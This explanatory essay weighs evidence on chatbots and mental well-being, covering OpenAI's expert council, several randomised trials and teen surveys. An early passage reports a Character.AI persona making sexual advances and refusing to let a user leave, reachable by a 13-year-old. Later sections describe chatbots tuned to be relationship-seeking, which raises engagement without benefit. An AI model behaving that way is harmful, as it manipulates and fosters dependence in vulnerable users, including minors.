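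McLean, an AI developer and former teacher, concedes that cases like the Florida boy's are "tragic and relatively rare". She worries mainly that many more teenagers may become dependent on a companion that never disagrees or needs anything from them, and so get less practice at real friendships. She admits that little published research covers teenagers. But if this harm is as widespread as she fears, ordinary trials should be able to detect it, unlike a harm that affects one in 100,000 people.

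McLean got her most useful evidence without a trial, by opening a Character.AI account with a 13-year-old's date of birth. She found that she could still have the same chats with a character that had made sexual advances and refused to let her leave when she used an adult account. A regulator doesn't need to know the effect on average well-being to decide that a company shouldn't offer this to a 13-year-old. McLean wants enforced age restrictions with checks that protect privacy, but she also wants companies to remove sexualised or manipulative characters from services that children can reach. Her second request is close to the targeted regulation that Mansfield and colleagues prefer.

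The main reply is that restrictions can hurt people too. Bear warns that vulnerable young people find support and information in the online spaces that a ban would close to them. Dohnány and colleagues write that some chatbot users report benefits, including fewer suicidal thoughts. In the earlier example, if ChatGPT also prevented a crisis in two users in 100,000, it would protect 24,000 people while harming 12,000, so a complete ban would do more harm than it prevented. A trial of 1,000 people would be too small to detect either the benefit or the harm.

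The more a rule takes away from users, therefore, the more evidence it should need. Teaching a chatbot not to validate plans for self-harm takes away almost nothing, and waiting for a trial would be foolish. Barring all teenagers from chatbots could deprive some of them of a great deal, so it needs much stronger evidence. California's companion chatbot law, in force since the start of 2026, takes away relatively little. It requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to remind young users every three hours to take a break. Companies must also report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, and those reports could give researchers some of the data they lack. The psychiatrist Eric Lin, who testified for a similar law in Washington State, told Mills Rodrigo that acting fast would give lawmakers a chance to see whether such measures work, but that he would like more data from the companies.

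### Inside OpenAI's council

Przybylski has also advised OpenAI, one of the companies whose products are in dispute. In October 2025 the company named him one of eight members of its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. The council's job is to advise OpenAI, ask it questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI remains responsible for its decisions, according to its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025).

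OpenAI had already consulted many of the experts informally, including about parental controls and the wording of alerts to parents whose teenager may be in distress. The company doesn't say who gave which advice, so Przybylski's role in those features, if any, is unknown.

By June 2026 OpenAI's page listed only six members and no longer included Przybylski or Sara Johansen of Stanford. The page was still dated October 2025 and included no explanation for the change. It isn't clear whether the two resigned, completed a fixed term or left in some other way.

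None of the six remaining biographies mentions suicide prevention, which is surprising because OpenAI announced the council two months after the Raine lawsuit. However, David Mohr of Northwestern University studies the treatment of depression, and OpenAI says it took guidance from suicide-prevention organisations, as well as the council and a network of more than 260 physicians, on Trusted Contact, a feature that can alert someone close to a user in a serious safety situation.

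The council's best-known advice concerned erotic chat. Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. When OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, members unanimously opposed it, the Wall Street Journal reported. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent and that minors would find a way to access it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI had already told them that it planned to go ahead.

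Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes the council as having eight members at the time, which would include Przybylski. Neither account reports anything he said or names the member whose remark about suicide made the headlines. His opposing the launch would not have contradicted the *Lancet* paper, since advising a company to hold back a product requires less evidence than asking a government to ban one.

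OpenAI's age-prediction system at one stage mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that error rate could have let about 12 million of them into erotic chats. OpenAI told the Journal that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely, though it still intended to release the feature. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said it wanted to concentrate on other products, and that internal concerns and technical problems had also played a part. The council may have helped to delay erotic chat, but OpenAI's own employees had raised similar concerns, so it is hard to tell how much difference the advisers made.

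### Does advising companies compromise his research?

Przybylski discloses his company roles. In January 2026 his Oxford Internet Institute page listed his roles on the OpenAI council and Google's Expert Advisory on Youth & Tech, with a statement that he "donates any profits to charity". It did not specify whether either company paid him, how much, or which charities benefited. He also disclosed in the *Lancet* paper that he received funding as a consultant to the Sync Digital Wellbeing Program, which his Oxford page lists as a role from 2022 to 2024.

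Giving the money away removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an adviser may also value access, influence and good relations with the people he meets. His scepticism about blanket bans suits companies that want teenage users. A company being sued over its product's effect on mental health also benefits from having an Oxford professor on its council, whatever he tells it in private.

There is little sign that his OpenAI role shaped his published views. He was sceptical of the alarm about screens by 2019, and the *Lancet* paper came out nine months before OpenAI announced the council. Industry ties also don't always make researchers complacent, since three of the authors who warned about chatbots and delusions work at Microsoft AI or Google DeepMind. Mansfield and colleagues propose disclosure rules that would cover interests "both for and against", so the rules would also apply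 to critics who earn money from books about the harms of phones.

His argument that science needs company access is strong, but it doesn't by itself justify an advisory role. Independent researchers need records to analyse and the freedom to publish their findings. OpenAI describes meetings and regular check-ins with the council but doesn't mention research data. A scientist could sit on such a council for years without learning whether ChatGPT harms one user in 100,000, which an outside researcher with donated chat histories and hospital records might discover.

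Advisers could still do some good if the public could see their advice and how the company responded. OpenAI promised to share "what comes out of this work", but the public learned from the Wall Street Journal that the council opposed erotic chat.

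## Do studies of chatbots and well-being meet the standard he sets?

Przybylski is not known to have published or registered a study on chatbots and well-being since the *Lancet* paper appeared in January 2025. Others at his institute have studied the subject, including Florence Enock and Helen Margetts, who surveyed the British public about chatbots, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI*. Przybylski is also not known to have publicly assessed other people's chatbot studies, so the comparison below applies the *Lancet* paper's criteria without his endorsement.

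Five studies show the range of evidence. Fang, Liu and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked people to use ChatGPT for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed people who use Character.AI (*The Rise of AI Companions*, 2025). Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how hard a chatbot tried to befriend people (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College (*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, 2025).

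| Study | Adults and length | Comparison | Main result (SD = standard deviation) | Record of use | Preregistered | Company role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981, four weeks | Nine combinations of voice or text and topic, randomised | No significant differences | Logs | Yes | OpenAI staff were co-authors |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,131, one survey | Companionship users and others, not randomised | Well-being 0.48 SD lower | Self-report, plus 237 donated histories | Unclear | None apparent |
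| Zhao and colleagues | 625, two weeks plus follow-up | 14 days or one day without AI, randomised | Loneliness 0.10 SD lower | Logs and self-report | Yes, with changes | None apparent |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, four weeks | Five versions from cold to warm, randomised | No benefit to psychosocial health | Logs | Yes | One co-author was at Mercor, an AI company |
| Heinz and colleagues | 210, four weeks plus follow-up | Therabot or waiting list, randomised | Depression about 0.85 SD lower | Logs | Yes | None, but Therabot's developers ran the trial |

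None of the five teams studied anyone under 18, though the *Lancet* paper is about children and adolescents. It is also unclear whether outsiders can obtain the data and check the results. Conversations are harder to share than survey answers because they can identify people, and Zhang and colleagues paraphrased even the short examples they published. In other ways this research is ahead of most work on social media, because four of the five teams randomly assigned participants and all had at least some record of what people did.

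### Why heavy users look worse off

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They detected no significant effect of these conditions on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures whichever group they were in. The trial became known for this link between heavy ChatGPT use and loneliness, but the researchers didn't randomise how much people used it.

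So the famous result is a correlation found inside a randomised trial. Lonely participants may have had more reason to keep chatting. Fang herself was wary of people concluding that more use necessarily does harm, according to the MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*. She pointed out that the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT makes people lonelier than using no chatbot. Participants also used it for only about five minutes a day on average. To test heavy use, researchers would have to assign some people to five minutes a day and others to an hour.

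The gap among Character.AI users is much larger. When Zhang and colleagues asked people for their main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% chose companionship, and this group's well-being was 0.48 of a standard deviation lower than that of the other users. That puts a typical companionship user at about the 32nd percentile of the others. But people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to choose companionship, so some of the gap may have existed before they started using Character.AI, as in the earlier example of isolated teenagers and a harmless app.

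The survey does support the *Lancet* article's criticism of counting hours. More intensive chatbot use overall was associated with higher well-being, while companionship use was associated with lower well-being, especially when it was intensive. A researcher who had measured only the amount of use might have concluded that Character.AI was good for people. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Few people chose companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" in their own descriptions of it.

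Following people over time helps, but it can still leave the order of events unclear. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users again after an average of 12 months, reaching 439 of the original 1,182. How engaged people had been at the start had no significant direct link with their later well-being. But people who stayed heavily engaged spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. This indirect link between early engagement and later well-being was only 0.02 to 0.03 of a standard deviation. The researchers also measured current chatbot use, time with others and current well-being in the same follow-up survey, so the pattern would look the same whether people lost touch with friends and then turned to Character.AI, or used it heavily and then saw less of their friends.

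In another 12-month study, of adults in four English-speaking countries, loneliness appeared to lead people to chatbots for company, and that use may then have made them lonelier (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). Headlines tend to mention only the second effect. For example, PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) is about the Stanford researchers' Character.AI work, which was not an experiment.

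### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by randomly assigning how long people went without AI assistants. They recruited 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and asked 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from any device. Participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical purposes, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

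Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). The standard deviation here measures how much participants' loneliness varied at the start of the study. A difference of this size would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. If the longer break made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about three times in 100. The p-value also implies a plausible range of roughly 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate.

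It has a believable explanation. The 14-day group reported more contact with people in person, and some described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for things, such as recipes, that they would normally have asked an AI for. In the final survey, 7.7% of the group's written answers mentioned this kind of substitution. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in working time, mood or broader well-being.

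The trial's loneliness result is fragile for several reasons. Participants knew which group they were in, and someone who has just given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable and answer accordingly. The reward for complying was $80 in the 14-day group and $5.71 in the other, which may be why 86% of the first group and only 74% of the second completed the final survey. The researchers adjusted for the missing people and got similar results, but such adjustments can't correct for unmeasured differences. They designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.3, three times what they found, and small effects that reach significance in such trials tend to be overestimates.

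They also changed their main analysis after preregistering it, to use all the surveys instead of just the first and last. The original kind of analysis gave an estimate of similar size. Because they had registered loneliness as a separate hypothesis, they didn't correct its p-value for the other main outcomes they tested. That choice is defensible, but the result would not have been statistically significant after a strict correction for three outcomes.

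Two weeks after participants were free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 (p = 0.02). This could mean that they had formed lasting habits, such as phoning a sister for advice. But only 442 of the 625 answered this survey, and the estimate is so imprecise that the apparent growth from 0.10 could be due to chance. Participants in the 14-day group said they were still using AI much less than the others, but ChatGPT logs from the 326 who shared them showed no significant difference in use between the groups. Some may have cut back on other assistants, which those logs didn't cover, but Przybylski has also warned for years about this sort of gap between reported and recorded use.

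Even so, this is the best evidence so far that everyday AI use makes some adults slightly lonelier. Another team needs to repeat the study, partly because several of its researchers also ran both Character.AI studies. It provides little evidence about companion apps, because no longer asking ChatGPT for recipes is very different from no longer talking to a simulated boyfriend.

### Do chatbots make anyone feel better?

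The largest effect in the table is a benefit. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported that symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average among people with depression who used Therabot. Some of that improvement would have happened anyway, since depression scores also fell by nearly three points in four weeks among people on the waiting list, compared with about six points in the Therabot group. Only the difference between the groups can be credited to the treatment, and it is still large.

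It is less certain what exactly helped. The trial assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list, and the Therabot group received daily prompts to use it for four weeks, as The Mental Elf explains. A waiting list offers no prompts, attention or reason to expect improvement, so any of these could account for part of the effect. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, used a more informative design, randomly assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone. But with about 60 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of around half a standard deviation or more.

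Therabot is also a poor guide to companion apps. Its developers built it to deliver established therapy techniques to adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, and researchers were ready to step in if a participant was in danger or the chatbot gave a bad answer. Nobody does that for a teenager talking to a Character.AI persona late at night. A therapy chatbot is meant to make the patient need it less, whereas a companion app usually earns more when people keep coming back. The Therabot team made the same distinction, writing that existing companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms", according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Likewise, the students' gains in positive feelings in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) came from Flourish, an app designed to improve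 well-being.

The evidence that companion chatbots relieve loneliness is thinner. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) had people talk to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week and rate their loneliness before and after each session. The study was preregistered, but the control group only answered the questions once a day, and almost any pleasant conversation might do better than that. In another preregistered experiment, 296 first-year university students spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting a randomly chosen fellow student, or writing a short journal entry. Texting the fellow student reduced loneliness more than texting Sam, according to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to Replika or word games for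 three weeks and found no significant average effect on social health.

Kirk and colleagues came closest to the experiment that Przybylski's co-authors recommend for games, in which two versions of a product differ in only one respect. They took an open AI model from Meta and adjusted its internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm, chatty and relationship-seeking. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Because participants saw only one version, they had little reason to expect a particular result. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later.

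A month of conversations did not discernibly improve psychosocial health. The friendlier versions scored 11 points out of 100 higher for engagement than the colder ones in the first session, but only four points higher in the twentieth. People who had the friendlier versions were also about six points sadder when conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as people coming to want the chatbot more while liking it less, as can happen with addictive products.

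The measurements don't fully support that comparison. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* that a review of 12 studies found no proof that people's bonds with AI amount to true attachment or addiction. True attachment would include seeking comfort from the chatbot when distressed and relying on it as a secure base, and addiction would involve losing control or carrying on despite real harm. Feeling a little sad when a chat ends doesn't meet either definition. The trial does show that designers can increase one sign of dependence without improving users' lives, which is useful for regulators to know.

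*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 British adults. Most of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes followed its advice, but the advice did not improve their well-being.

### What teenagers in England report

Evidence about teenagers still consists mainly of surveys. Researchers in Oxford's psychiatry department, led by Hannah Okechukwu, analysed answers from 24,132 students, mostly aged 11 to 18, in the 2025 OxWell Student Survey. Only 2.7%, or 662 students, had used a general-purpose chatbot for mental health support in the past year, according to *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026). Of those who rated the help, 56% found it useful and 13% did not. Among the chatbot users, about 92% had also had support from elsewhere, such as friends, family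 or health services, but 63% still wanted more.

These numbers offer some reassurance that teenagers aren't replacing people with chatbots. But the remaining 8%, about 52 students, had no other support, and they are the ones a researcher would most want to follow. The schools were mainly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool and were not a random sample, and nearly 8,000 students stopped before they reached the question. The question covered tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini, so it would miss a girl who confides in a Character.AI boyfriend, and she might not call that mental health support anyway. Dolan notes that published estimates of how many AI users seek emotional support range from 3% to 70%, largely because researchers define it differently.

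Karen Mansfield, who led the *Lancet* paper, also led the team that wrote the OxWell survey's *Study protocol*. It isn't clear whether she or any of Przybylski's other co-authors worked on the chatbot analysis. By the *Lancet* criteria, the survey does well because it covers young people and their reasons for using AI. It provides weak evidence about causes because it collected data only once and relied on students' own accounts.

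### How much does a small average matter?

In these trials, general-purpose and companion chatbots appear to have small or undetectable average effects, good or bad, on adults' well-being over two to four weeks. Even the loneliness result is tiny by the measure Przybylski used in 2019. A difference of 0.10 between two groups of equal size accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in loneliness, less than the 0.4% in his best-known finding.

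The share of variation a result explains can be a misleading measure of its importance when a product has a billion users. A result can explain a quarter of one per cent of the variation and still deserve attention from the companies that make chatbots. If severe loneliness begins two standard deviations above the average, about 23 people in every 1,000 are severely lonely. If everyone became 0.10 of a standard deviation less lonely, that number would fall to about 18, or roughly half a million fewer severely lonely people for every 100 million users. This calculation assumes that the effect is real, lasts, and is the same for everyone, none of which Zhao and colleagues have established.

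Applying the *Lancet* criteria mechanically would also exclude useful evidence. Company involvement is a reason for caution, but OpenAI staff co-wrote a paper reporting that heavy users of the company's product did worse. Researchers could not ethically assign an isolated 14-year-old to use a romantic companion app. With consent from teenagers and parents, they could pay existing users to take a two-week break, as Zhao and colleagues did with adults.

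The criteria leave out several things that are important in these trials. They set no minimum length, and four weeks is short for a relationship that people may keep up for years. They don't address participants' expectations, which are hard to avoid when people know they have given up AI. They also don't cover how quickly the product changes. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. A trial that finds no harm may therefore have tested a chatbot with noticeably less of this behaviour than the one teenagers are using when the results come out.
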